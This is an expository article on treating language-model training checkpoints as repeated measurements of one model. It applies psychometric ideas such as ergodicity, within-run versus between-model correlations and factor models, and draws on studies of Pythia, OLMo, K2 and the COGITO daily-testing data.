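# Training checkpoints as repeated measurements of one model: capability correlations, order of emergence and interventions

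## What a checkpoint is and how one model can be measured repeatedly

A training checkpoint is a copy of a language model's weights that the developer saves at a known point during training. A few hundred checkpoints record how the model changed, and anyone with access to them can give each one the same tests. This design resembles a longitudinal study in psychology, where researchers test the same person repeatedly over several years. In most studies of how language models' abilities relate to one another, researchers instead test many finished models once each and look at which scores are correlated. The two designs may give different answers because scores vary for different reasons in each.

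### How training produces checkpoints

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark from a fixed vocabulary. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, or parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Small research models have a few million weights, and large models have hundreds of billions.

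Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. The weights start at random values. The training program takes a batch of text, compares the model's predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Each update is called a training step. After pretraining, developers usually continue training on a smaller, more carefully chosen body of text (mid-training) and then train the model for conversation, reasoning or tool use (post-training).

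*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI built specifically so that others could study training. Each model trained for 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens (1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens), or just under 300 billion tokens in total. The developers saved the weights at step 0, before any learning, then at every power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to the end, which makes 154 checkpoints per model.

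A random number generator sets a model's initial weights and shuffles its training text. The seed is the number that starts the generator, so the same seed gives the same random choices. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models again with new seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the make-up of the batches. Their software shuffles documents before it cuts them into sequences, so a new seed changes the sequences as well as their order. A training run is one complete training of one model, with a fixed architecture, data, data order and seed.

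### Scores, correlations and factors

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, or items, and a model's accuracy on it is the share of items it answers correctly. Researchers usually want to measure something broader, a capability, which they infer from scores on several tasks. For example, *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) treats the benchmarks ARC Challenge and MMLU as measures of the same capability, knowledge and reasoning, and checks whether a model's rank on one predicts its rank on the other.

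Scores can misrepresent a model's capability, particularly early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports a test of whether Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model distinguished singular from plural subjects. At step 512, a simple classifier could identify the answer from the model's internal state almost perfectly, but the model's own outputs were still at chance. A low score at an early checkpoint may therefore mean that the model has the information but cannot yet express it.

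A correlation summarises how closely two sets of scores move together. For tasks $j$ and $k$ it is

$$r_{jk} = \frac{\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j)(x_{ik}-\bar{x}_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_{ij}-\bar{x}_j)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (x_{ik}-\bar{x}_k)^2}}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the score of observation $i$ on task $j$ and the bars mark averages. The value runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if observations that are above average on one task tend to be above average on the other. With many tasks there are many such correlations, and a factor is an unobserved variable that researchers infer to account for them compactly. If models that do well at arithmetic also do well at translation and at law questions, a single general factor behind all three scores might explain the pattern. Whether that factor corresponds to anything inside a model is a separate matter, and the correlations alone cannot settle it.

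### A box with three sides

The formula doesn't specify what counts as an "observation", and the designs differ in what they treat as one. All the scores that anyone could collect form a three-dimensional array indexed by model, task and checkpoint, where $x_{mjt}$ is the score of model $m$ on task $j$ at checkpoint $t$. Psychologists use the same kind of array, with persons, tests and occasions in place of models, tasks and checkpoints.

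A between-model correlation is calculated across models $m$ at a fixed checkpoint, normally the end of training. Each model contributes one pair of scores. The models differ in size, data and training compute, and any of these differences can raise both scores.

A within-run correlation uses checkpoints of one model, so size and architecture stay fixed while the amount of training, $t$, varies. Two scores that both rise over training will correlate strongly even if they are otherwise unrelated. Researchers therefore often detrend the series first, removing the smooth rise or fall and correlating only the departures from it.

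Researchers can also compare runs at the same checkpoint that have the same architecture and training text but different seeds. The models are all the same size and have had the same amount of training, so a correlation between scores on two tasks has to come from differences in the initial weights or in how the text was shuffled into batches.

The correlation between two abilities across different models can differ, even in sign, from their correlation across checkpoints of one model. Suppose that larger models are better than smaller ones at both programming and poetry, and that every developer switches to code-heavy data near the end of training, which raises programming scores and lowers poetry scores. The two abilities then correlate positively across finished models but negatively within the last part of any one run. Both correlations are correct, but one can't be substituted for the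 other. Statistics across individuals carry over to one individual under a condition called ergodicity, which has to be shown rather than assumed.

Some studies combine data from different models with data from checkpoints of the same model. Hofmann and colleagues estimated how hard each benchmark item is from the answers of 102 different models, then used those estimates to score between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six training runs. This method relies on the assumption that an item hard for a weak finished model is also hard for an unfinished one.

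### Which checkpoints are public

Nearly all research of this kind depends on checkpoints published by a few groups. One source is Pythia, which van der Wal and colleagues extended with nine new seeds at each of five sizes, for a total of 45 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints. The Allen Institute for AI began its series with *OLMo* (2024), which released more than 500 checkpoints of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, along with a tool for looking up which text the model saw at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the second generation, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the third.

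The LLM360 project started with two 7-billion-parameter models, Amber and CrystalCoder. Their release included the optimizer states, the running totals that a training program needs to resume from a checkpoint exactly where it left off (*LLM360*, 2023). Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) moved up to 65 billion parameters in *LLM360 K2*, and *K2-V2* (2025) to 70 billion, with about 12 trillion tokens. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the same line of work, has the largest collection so far, with six models. Its flagship is a mixture-of-experts model with 375 billion parameters, of which each token passes through only about 23 billion.

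The spacing between checkpoints varies widely. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) gives the spacing for two recent models, and *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) gives the range for OLMo 2.

| Collection | Parameters | Training tokens | Public checkpoints | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million to 12 billion | 300 billion | 154 per model | Biderman and colleagues |
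| PolyPythias | 14 to 410 million, ten seeds per size | 300 billion | 154 per run | van der Wal and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 | 7 to 32 billion | up to 6 trillion | 7B model: from 1 billion to about 4 trillion tokens in the main stage | *2 OLMo 2 Furious*; *Left-right asymmetry* |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | up to 5.9 trillion in pretraining | 7B model: about every 4 billion tokens | Ettinger and colleagues; *Tracing Persona Vectors* |
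| LLM360 K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 140 | Liu, Tan and colleagues |
| K2-Horizon | 0.9 to 375 billion | 5 to 22 trillion in pretraining | 380 across six models and all stages | *K2-Horizon* |

The spacing of checkpoints limits which changes they can show. *Learning to Read Out* found that the last layer of the Pythia models, which turns internal states into token probabilities, changes most between roughly steps 512 and 1,600, or 1 to 3.5 billion tokens into training. Pythia has several checkpoints around then. Olmo 3 has none between steps 0 and 1,000. Apertus-8B, another fully open model, has one about every 210 billion tokens, so a change as early as Pythia's would end long before its first checkpoint. Storage is part of the reason for gaps. Each K2 checkpoint takes up more than 100 gigabytes, and Liu, Tan and colleagues uploaded only 120 of the 360 they had saved in the first stage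 of training.

Frontier developers release much less. Many sell access to their strongest models without publishing any weights. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the final weights but, as *K2-Horizon* notes, rarely the intermediate checkpoints. Before 2026, the largest models with any public checkpoints had around 176 billion parameters, the size of BLOOM. The survey by Biderman and colleagues listed eight checkpoints per model for the BLOOM suite. The 375-billion-parameter flagship of K2-Horizon narrows the gap. On its developers' own tests, it is competitive with open-weight models released around the same time and trails mainly in expert-level science.

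Studies have not yet made full use of the available checkpoints. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one of the broader studies, sampled about 20 checkpoints from each of nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters. Hofmann's group studied models with up to 65 billion. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used all 154 checkpoints only for the smallest Pythia model, which has 14 million parameters, and 20 for each of the others. These findings apply to small and medium-sized models, mostly in pretraining, and there is little direct evidence on whether they hold for frontier models.

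### How a run resembles a growing person, and how it does not

A model in training resembles a growing person in some ways. Each checkpoint builds on the weights left by earlier training, and the model changes faster in some periods than in others. Its training text may shift from general to specialised, somewhat as schooling does. A test that suits the end of training may be useless at the beginning, when the model is guessing every answer, just as a university exam is a poor measure of a six-year-old's abilities.

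An ordinary benchmark evaluation runs the model without updating its weights, so testing does not change the checkpoint. People who take the same test twice tend to improve because they remember it, and psychologists who study change have to correct for this practice effect. Researchers can give a checkpoint every item in every benchmark, in any order, years after training ended. Hofmann and colleagues collected over 13 million item-level results in this way. A similar practice effect can still arise if the training text contains the test questions. *OLMo* cites an acknowledgment by the developers of Meta's Llama 2 that the model's pretraining data contained MMLU test material. When this happens, later checkpoints may have been trained on test questions that were not yet in the training data of earlier ones.

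Anyone who has a checkpoint's weights can also copy them and train each copy differently. Each such continuation is a branch. Biderman and colleagues went back to late checkpoints and repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones. The retrained models showed less gender bias on a targeted benchmark than the original run, which had the same training up to the branch. The K2-Horizon team trained five specialists from a single checkpoint, including one for search and one for scientific reasoning, and then merged them into one model by combining their weights. Researchers can't branch a child's development, and branching is the main reason to think we can learn something from checkpoints that we can't learn from longitudinal studies of people.

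Developers can also restart training from a saved checkpoint or average several checkpoints together, so a published series may not record one uninterrupted run. During the training of K2, Liu, Tan and colleagues saw two large jumps in the model's prediction error. They restarted from earlier checkpoints and published the abandoned stretches separately, so the main series leaves out both jumps. For five of the six K2-Horizon models, the team averaged each model's last pretraining checkpoints before going on to mid-training, which produced weights that had not occurred at any step of the run.

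Step number is also only a rough counterpart of age. In Pythia, the learning rate, which scales the size of each update, rises briefly at the start of training and then declines until the end. A checkpoint from halfway through therefore differs from the final model of a run planned to be half as long, because in the shorter run the learning rate would have finished declining.

### What counts as the individual

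If checkpoints are occasions of measurement, the natural counterpart of the person being measured is the training run. An architecture is a poor fit because two runs can share it and still develop differently. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found that Pythia models of one size learned a simple repetition task at different times depending on the seed, and that some of the smallest never learned it. A model family fits even less well. The Pythia models of different sizes were all trained on the same text in the same order, which makes them more like siblings in one household than like one person. A branch is the same individual as its parent run until the two split, and a different one afterwards.

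The drawback of this choice is that the 154 checkpoints of Pythia-12B are all measurements of one model, however many benchmarks anyone runs on them. Nearly all the larger public models were also trained only once. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with different seeds, but those checkpoints are not public, and their own repeated runs only go up to 410 million parameters.

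This raises three questions. Do capabilities that correlate across models also correlate across the checkpoints of a single run? Do capabilities appear in the same order in different runs, if a capability "appears" when its task score first passes a chosen threshold, as in the work of Liu, Sun and colleagues? And what can researchers learn from training a checkpoint further on different data, or from transplanting part of one checkpoint's internal computation into another, that they could not learn from correlations?

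## When relations across individuals also hold within one individual

Psychologists have long disagreed about whether a correlation across many people describes any one of them. Peter Molenaar argued in *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004) that it usually doesn't. Idiographic research studies one individual at a time, whereas most psychologists measure many people once each. Lundh (2023), in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*, quotes Molenaar's central claim that a structure found across people carries over to variation within a person "only under very strict conditions", which real psychological processes hardly ever meet. Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, base the claim on the ergodic theorems, a set of mathematical results that apply to anything researchers can measure repeatedly,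 including a model in training.

### The two conditions for ergodicity

Psychologists borrowed the word "ergodic" from statistical mechanics. A process is ergodic if statistics taken across many individuals at one time equal those taken from one individual over many times. Von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020), in *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, state the condition for covariances. Let $\Sigma_{mt}$ be the covariance matrix of individual $m$ at time $t$, a table with the variance of each task score on its diagonal and the covariance of each pair of tasks in the other cells. Strict ergodicity requires

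$$\Sigma_{mt} = \Sigma \quad \text{for every } m \text{ and every } t.$$

This combines two conditions. Homogeneity means all individuals have the same matrix at any given time. Stationarity means each individual's matrix stays the same over time. Birney and Beckmann (2022), in *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility*, also require the averages to stay constant, so a score that drifts upward violates stationarity.

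MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*, a page on a Utrecht University methods site, gives the same two conditions. A process can meet one without meeting the other. Classical conditioning, the page's example, may be homogeneous because most people learn in a similar way, but it isn't stationary, because learning is a change.

Like conditioning, training a language model is meant to change the scores, so it breaks stationarity by design. The covariances can't stay fixed either. At step 0 every multiple-choice score is near chance, so there is little variation for two tasks to share. Late in training, scores on an easy task may be close to 100%, with little room to vary. The falling learning rate also shrinks each update, so scores should fluctuate less from one checkpoint to the next. Homogeneity is doubtful too, even for runs that differ only in seed. In experiments by Baherwani and colleagues,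 some of the smallest Pythia runs never learned a repetition task that others learned.

Correlations across models can still agree with those within a training run, but they are not guaranteed to. For example, a child's height and weight are not stationary, but they rise together as the child grows, and taller people also tend to be heavier. Von Oertzen's group treats ergodicity as a matter of degree, with some combinations of variables behaving similarly across and within individuals and others not.

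Nobody can fully test strict ergodicity in people, as von Oertzen and colleagues point out, because that would require observing the same person repeatedly at the same moment. With checkpoints, a researcher could approximate this by starting twenty branches from one checkpoint, giving each a different shuffle of the same text, and testing them all a thousand steps later. The spread of their scores would estimate how much the run's score at that step could have varied.

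### Splitting a covariance into two parts

Suppose researchers test $M$ runs at the same $T$ checkpoints. The score of run $m$ on task $j$ at checkpoint $t$ is the run's own average plus a deviation:

$$x_{mjt} = \bar{x}_{mj} + d_{mjt}.$$

The deviations of each run on each task sum to zero, because they are distances from that run's average. Let $b_{mj} = \bar{x}_{mj} - \bar{x}_j$ be the difference between the run's average and the average over all runs. The total covariance of tasks $j$ and $k$, over all $MT$ observations, is then

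$$C_{jk} = \frac{1}{MT}\sum_m \sum_t (b_{mj} + d_{mjt})(b_{mk} + d_{mkt}).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four products. Two of them combine a $b$, which is the same at every checkpoint, with a deviation. Those two vanish when summed over $t$, and the rest is

$$C_{jk} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m b_{mj}b_{mk}}_{\text{between individuals}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_t d_{mjt}d_{mkt}\right)}_{\text{average within individuals}}.$$

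This is true of any data set with equal numbers of checkpoints per run, and either part can be positive, negative or zero. The second part is an average, so it can be close to zero when half the runs have a positive covariance and half a negative one.

Von Oertzen and colleagues use typing to show how the signs can differ. Speed and accuracy draw on the same mental resources. People with more of them type both faster and more accurately, so the two correlate positively across typists. A typist who hurries makes more mistakes, so speed and accuracy correlate negatively across the pages one person types. With all variances set to 1, correlations of 0.5 between typists and −0.5 within each typist cancel out, and the total correlation is 0.

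A researcher who tested each typist on a single page would expect to find that correlation of 0, because a single score contains both the typist's average and the deviation for that page. Likewise, a between-model correlation based on one final checkpoint per model reflects both lasting differences between the models and the incidental effects of the last stretch of training on each. Averaging each model's scores over several late checkpoints before correlating would reduce those incidental effects.

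The paper's method, Ergodic Subspace Analysis, separates between-individual from within-individual variation when there are many tasks. It averages the between-individual and within-individual matrices, rescales the scores so that this average has the same variance in every direction, and finds the directions in which the between-individual part is largest and smallest. Each direction's value is the between-individual share of its variance minus the within-individual share, so it ranges from −1 to 1. In the typing example, the sum of speed and accuracy has 75% of its variance between typists and 25% within them, which gives a value of 0.5. The difference between speed and accuracy has the opposite split and a value of −0.5. Von Oertzen's group suggests treating directions with values between −0.1 and 0.1 as ergodic.

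In their simulations, the standard error of the largest such value fell from 0.2 with 25 individuals and 25 occasions to 0.06 with 250 of each, and almost all of the improvement came from adding individuals. By this standard, PolyPythias has plenty of checkpoints but too few runs, with only ten per model size. Real checkpoints probably add even less than the simulated occasions did, because neighbouring checkpoints share nearly all their training, whereas the simulated deviations were independent of one another.

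### Two scores that rise together

A small calculation shows how far a shared rise can inflate a within-run correlation. Take two accuracy scores, in percentage points, that follow the same rising trend $g_t$ with separate noise around it:

$$x_{1t} = g_t + e_{1t}, \qquad x_{2t} = g_t + e_{2t}.$$

Let the trend have a variance of 9 across the checkpoints, which is what a steady rise of about 10.4 points gives, and let each noise term have a variance of 1 and no relation to the trend. If $c$ is the covariance of the two noise terms, the correlation of the raw scores is

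$$r = \frac{9 + c}{9 + 1}.$$

With independent noise, $c = 0$ and the raw correlation is 0.90. Detrending removes $g_t$ and leaves a correlation of 0. If the two noise terms instead have a correlation of −0.5, one score tends to be below the trend when the other is above it. The detrended correlation is then −0.5, but the raw correlation is still 0.85. Even if the noise terms were exact opposites, the raw correlation would only fall to 0.80.

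Benchmark scores often rise by much more than 10 points. A steady climb from 25% to 65% has a variance of about 133. With the same noise, the raw correlation is 0.99 if the noise is independent and 0.985 if the noise terms are exact opposites. A high correlation between raw scores across checkpoints is therefore almost no evidence about whether two capabilities depend on each other.

Detrending requires the researcher to decide how smooth a trend is. Von Oertzen's group, applying their method to daily cognitive tests from the COGITO study, used a filter with a standard deviation of three sessions. A more flexible filter follows the scores closely and removes some of the joint movement that researchers want to study. For example, if two task scores jump at the same checkpoint because both depend on one newly learned mechanism, the jump is the best evidence for that mechanism, but a flexible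 filter would treat much of it as trend and remove it. A stiff filter would leave part of the ordinary learning curve in the data.

Detrended scores are also less reliable. Most of the variance in a rising score comes from the trend, and much of what remains may be chance changes in which questions the model gets right. This noise pulls correlations towards zero, so a detrended correlation near zero can mean either that the capabilities are unrelated or that the departures from the trend are mostly error. To tell which, researchers can split each benchmark in half and check whether the departures on one half match those on the other.

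Removing a trend can sometimes make a process more ergodic. Von Oertzen and colleagues describe conditional equivalence, a condition under which ergodicity holds after researchers control for variables that are constant either over time or across persons. In their example, one such variable is general typing ability. For runs that follow the same schedule, the number of training steps is another, since it is the same for every run at a given checkpoint. Controlling for it subtracts the average learning curve, which removes the rise in averages, but it doesn't help if the covariances change during training.

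### Three correlations that answer different questions

Repeated runs make it possible to combine the trend and typing examples. Write the score of the run with seed $s$ as

$$x_{sjt} = g_{jt} + b_{sj} + w_{sjt},$$

where $g_{jt}$ is a learning curve common to all seeds, $b_{sj}$ is a lasting advantage or disadvantage of this run on task $j$, and $w_{sjt}$ is a passing deviation. Suppose the two tasks have the same learning curve with a variance of 9. The lasting differences have a variance of 1 and covary at 0.5 across seeds, and the passing deviations have a variance of 1 and covary at −0.5. One set of runs then gives three different correlations for the same two tasks.

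| What researchers correlate | Sources of covariance | Result in the example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels across the checkpoints of one run | Learning curve and passing deviations | (9 − 0.5) / 10 = 0.85 | Do both scores improve with training? |
| Detrended deviations across the checkpoints of one run | Passing deviations | −0.5 / 1 = −0.5 | When one score is above its usual course, is the other above its own? |
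| Scores across seeds at one checkpoint | Lasting differences and passing deviations | (0.5 − 0.5) / 2 = 0 | Are runs that do well on one task also the ones that do well on the other? |

Researchers can correlate gains, the change in each score from one checkpoint to the next, instead of detrended deviations. Taking differences removes a straight-line trend, and if the deviations are independent from one checkpoint to the next, the correlation of gains in the example is also −0.5. But learning curves are rarely straight, and two scores that both rise quickly at first and slowly later will have positively correlated gains even if their deviations are unrelated.

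The correlation across seeds depends on the checkpoint. In the example, every run follows the same learning curve. If some runs instead learn everything sooner, they will be ahead on both tasks while the scores are rising, so the correlation across seeds will be positive. It may disappear once the slower runs catch up.

These three correlations can also all differ from the between-model correlation, so two studies that both report that "reasoning and knowledge are correlated" may have measured different things.

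### Why a factor across individuals need not be a cause within one

Researchers who find a general factor often treat it as a cause, saying that a model does well at many tasks because it has a lot of some general ability. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) examines when such a statement is justified for latent variables, which are unobserved variables such as factors. In the standard factor model, the expected score of individual $m$ on task $j$ is $\lambda_j\theta_m$, where $\theta_m$ is the individual's position on the factor and $\lambda_j$, the task's loading, is how strongly the task depends on it. Borsboom and his co-authors accept that differences in $\theta$ between people can cause differences in their scores, but deny that the model supports the further claim that one person's $\theta$ causes that person's answers.

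The main reason is that a cause has to covary with its effect, and in data collected on one occasion each person's position on the factor is constant. Borsboom's group argues that a counterfactual about one person doesn't solve this problem. Their example is the claim that Einstein would have scored lower on an IQ test if he had been less intelligent. The data behind it come from comparing Einstein with other people, so they support the claim that someone less intelligent would have scored lower in his place, but they don't show what would happen if Einstein himself changed.

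Inferring the effect of a change within one person from differences between people is sound for height. If Einstein wore platform shoes, he could reach a higher shelf, just as a taller person could. Researchers know how to change one person's height and know that the change has the same effect as a height difference between two people. Nobody has shown this for intelligence.

A factor model can fit data across people well even when it does not hold within most of them. Borsboom's group cites simulations by Molenaar, Huizenga and Nesselroade in which each simulated person had a different structure, such as one factor for one person and two for another. A model with only one or two factors still fitted the data across people very well. Replicating the study on more people would not have revealed the problem, because each replication would have been another comparison across people.

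A general factor can also be missing from a step-by-step account of how someone answers a question. Borsboom's group imagines Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries some rules, notices that each number is the sum of the previous two and writes 13. Intelligence, as a dimension on which people differ, isn't one of the steps. Two people with the same overall score may fail an item for different reasons, one because he forgets the pattern and the other because he can't rotate a shape in his mind.

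Borsboom and colleagues sort latent variables by how they relate to the individual. A locally homogeneous variable has the same structure within each person as across people, as may be true of arousal. A locally heterogeneous variable has a clear structure across people but different structures within different people. A locally irrelevant variable differs between people but doesn't change within any of them. For language models, parameter count is an example of the last kind. It may account for much of the difference between finished models, but it stays constant throughout a training run, so it can't explain why one checkpoint scores higher than an earlier one.

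One assumption that psychologists can't test in people is easier to test in models. Suppose that 70% of people at John's level of intelligence answer a question correctly. Each of them may have a 70% chance of getting it right, or 70% may always get it right and 30% never. To find out, a researcher would have to ask John the same question many times and erase his memory in between, which the psychometric literature calls "intermediate brainwashing". A checkpoint can be tested repeatedly without this step because it doesn't remember earlier tests. If the model samples its answers at random, repeated testing estimates its probability of answering the item correctly. If the test always takes the model's most probable answer, the model gets the item either always right or always wrong. Repeated testing of one checkpoint can't show how the answers would change if the supposed general ability changed.

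A year later, *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) made that change central to its definition of validity. On this definition, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test scores. Correlations with other tests therefore don't make a test valid, and researchers should study how the attribute affects the scores. So a benchmark could be valid for comparing finished models but not for tracking one model in training. Early in Pythia's training, for instance, gains in the model's internal representation of whether subjects were singular or plural didn't raise its score.

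### How a shared mechanism could produce both patterns

The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a cause can't operate only between individuals. Borsboom (2015) describes and answers this objection in *What is causal about individual differences*. Weinberger relied on Judea Pearl's theory of causation, in which a claim that $X$ causes $Y$ is a claim about what would happen to $Y$ if someone intervened to set $X$. He argued that if intelligence causes test scores in a population, it must do so for at least some individuals in it, and changing the intelligence of one of those individuals should change their scores as the factor model predicts.

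Borsboom answers that a position on a factor is relative. A factor score of 1 means only that John is one standard deviation above the population average. To lower it to 0, one could change John or leave him alone and raise everyone else. Borsboom compares this to a cyclist who would have lost a race had he been slower or had a rival been faster. The causal claim can therefore be true without implying anything about what happens in John's head. However, Borsboom grants that this reading is unsatisfying and can't support the way psychologists use factors. A search for "genes for intelligence" hardly makes sense if intelligence is only a position in a ranking.

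His answer is logically sound, but it doesn't show that a common mechanism exists in practice. One is at least plausible for language models. Larger models generally predict text better than smaller ones, and later checkpoints generally predict it better than earlier ones. If better prediction improves many capabilities in the same way in both cases, it could play the role of height in the shelf example, and the between-model and within-run patterns would agree because they share a cause.

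Any two rising scores correlate within a run, so agreement between raw correlations would be weak evidence that the relations across finished models also hold within one run. Stronger evidence would come from detrending the scores from each of several runs, fitting a factor model to each run separately, and finding the same number of factors with similar loadings as across finished models. Borsboom's group recommends this kind of comparison for deciding whether a variable is locally homogeneous. Markedly different structures in different runs would be evidence against local homogeneity, provided that the detrended scores were reliable enough to show a structure.

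Even a close match wouldn't establish a single general cause. Birney and Beckmann discuss two other explanations of the positive manifold, the finding that all tasks in a set correlate positively. In mutualism, separate abilities strengthen one another as they develop. In process overlap theory, each pair of tasks shares some processes, but no single process contributes to every task. Under either explanation, a general factor can appear in the data, and they caution that network models of this kind may fit no better and no worse than models with a general cause.

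Interventions on checkpoints could help separate these explanations, because they predict different effects. If a general cause operates inside a run and an intervention raises it by $\delta$, the expected score on each task should rise by $\lambda_j\delta$, so a task with a loading of 0.8 should gain twice as much as one with a loading of 0.4. However, it is difficult to find an intervention that acts only on the general cause. Adding random noise to all the weights would probably lower every score, whether or not the scores have a common cause. Training a branch on one narrow skill is easier to interpret. Under mutualism, the improvement should spread to other abilities as training continues. Under process overlap, it should spread only to tasks that use the processes the extra training strengthened. A general-cause account predicts no improvement on other tasks if the extra training affects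 only what is specific to that skill.

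## What repeated testing of people has found

In the COGITO study, about a hundred adults took the same cognitive tests almost daily for half a year. The study provides the most direct evidence on how far correlations across people differ from those within one person. Other researchers have followed adults for years or decades to see whether people whose memory declines quickly also decline quickly in other abilities. Change over years is more like a model's training than daily ups and downs are, but it has to be analysed differently.

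### Nine tasks on a hundred days

*Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) analysed data from 101 COGITO participants aged 20 to 31, who each completed about 101 sessions over an average of 197 days. There were three tasks each for perceptual speed, episodic memory and working memory. In one speed task, participants decided whether two strings of digits were identical. In one episodic memory task, they recalled a list of 36 nouns in order. In one working memory task, they saw four digits, applied eight additions and subtractions to them, and entered the four results.

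The researchers set the presentation times of the memory tasks separately for each person, so that nobody would score near zero or near the maximum. People with better memories therefore saw the items more briefly, which made the daily scores unsuitable for comparing people. Instead, the researchers calculated between-person correlations from long test sessions before and after the daily phase, when everyone did each task at every presentation time. For each participant, they calculated a between-person correlation matrix at that participant's presentation times and compared it with the correlations across the participant's own daily sessions.

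To measure how far apart two matrices were, they used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the information lost when one probability distribution stands in for another. The loss depends on which distribution replaces which, so they added the two directions together. For normal distributions with correlation matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ of $K$ tasks, this gives, up to a constant factor,

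$$D = \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2^{-1} + \Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{-1}\right) - 2K,$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the two matrices are the same, both products are the identity matrix, the trace is $2K$ and $D$ is zero. For speed and accuracy in typing, with a correlation of 0.5 between typists and −0.5 within each, $D$ is 2.67.

The average divergence between a participant's own matrix and the matching between-person matrix was 5.90. Some divergence would occur by chance, because 101 sessions give only an estimate of a person's correlations. In simulations where every session followed the between-person pattern, the divergence averaged 0.85. Even for the participant closest to that pattern, the 95% confidence interval for the divergence ran from 1.93 to 4.03.

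Schmiedek and colleagues made two comparisons to help judge the size of 5.90. Altering the between-person matrix to make the three abilities unrelated moved it by 0.80, and making them perfectly correlated, so that they formed a single factor, moved it by 11.36. They describe 5.90 as right in between. The difference is large, but it doesn't mean that abilities within a person are halfway to a single factor, because $D$ rises steeply as correlations approach 1. For two tasks, lowering the correlation from 0.5 to 0.05 gives a $D$ of 0.55, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 gives 8.2.

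The simulations also treated the sessions as independent, although performance on one day may resemble performance on the next. For nine uncorrelated tasks and $n$ independent sessions, the divergence expected by chance is $72/(n-11)$, or 0.80 for 101 sessions. For the divergence expected by chance to reach 5.90, the 101 sessions would have to provide only as much information as about 23 independent ones. Such strong dependence seems unlikely for people tested on separate days, but it's a serious possibility for neighbouring checkpoints, which share nearly all their training.

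### A weaker general factor within people

The researchers repeated the analysis after detrending each person's scores to remove slow changes, such as improvement with practice. They also calculated the first principal component of each matrix, the weighted sum of the nine scores that captures the most variance. The squares of its weights add up to 1, so nine equal weights would each be one third and add up to 3. A lower sum means the tasks contribute unequally or some have negative weights.

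| Measure | Between people, before the daily sessions | Within a person, raw scores | Within a person, detrended scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average divergence from the between-person matrix | – | 5.90 | 5.67 |
| Average divergence between two people's own matrices | – | 6.84 | 3.01 |
| Sum of weights on the first component | 2.93 | 2.08 | 1.06 |
| Loading of working memory on the general factor | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
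| Loading of episodic memory on the general factor | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Loading of perceptual speed on the general factor | 0.27 | 0.55 | −0.06 |

The loadings in the table come from factor models of the average matrices. Perceptual speed had a higher loading within people than between them when the scores included the practice trend, but no loading within people once the trend was removed. So on days when participants were quicker than usual for them, their memory didn't tend to be better than usual. Working memory and episodic memory still varied together, but weakly. The working memory tasks had detrended loadings of 0.16 to 0.44 on working memory, which therefore explained only 3% to 19% of the variance in each task.

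Detrending made people much more alike but no closer to the between-person pattern, so much of the difference between individuals in the raw data must have come from how they improved with practice. Some of the remaining difference of 3.01 is also due to chance. If the tasks were uncorrelated, two matrices that each come from 101 independent sessions would be about 1.6 apart even if everyone had the same structure.

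Measurement error is probably also part of the reason the general factor is weak. Schmiedek et al. (2013) analyzed data from the younger participants and 103 older adults and found that systematic differences between days were reliable but small compared with the overall variation in performance. The simulations behind the 0.85 didn't allow for tests being less reliable at measuring changes within people than differences between them.

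Schmiedek and colleagues also used the correlations to predict each person's score on one task from the same day's scores on the other eight. For almost all tasks, equations based on the between-person correlation matrix predicted the detrended scores no better than the person's own average did, and sometimes worse. Equations based on the person's own matrix did best, but the researchers appear to have fitted and tested them on the same sessions. With eight predictors and 101 sessions, even an equation fitted to pure noise would seem to explain about 8% of the variance.

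Practice also affected the between-person pattern, which was different half a year later. The between-person matrices from before and after the daily sessions were 4.15 apart, and the correlation between the speed tasks and a paper-and-pencil test of speed fell from 0.58 to 0.28. The detrended within-person matrices were even further from the later between-person pattern, at 14.08, so practice is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

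One explanation for the mismatch is that people divide their effort differently from day to day. Schmiedek and colleagues suggest that someone might do well on one task at the expense of another on Monday, then the reverse on Tuesday. The two scores would then correlate negatively across days, yet the person would improve on both over time, which contributes to a positive correlation across people. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no records of mood or motivation for individual tasks.

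### Individual differences in mood and personality

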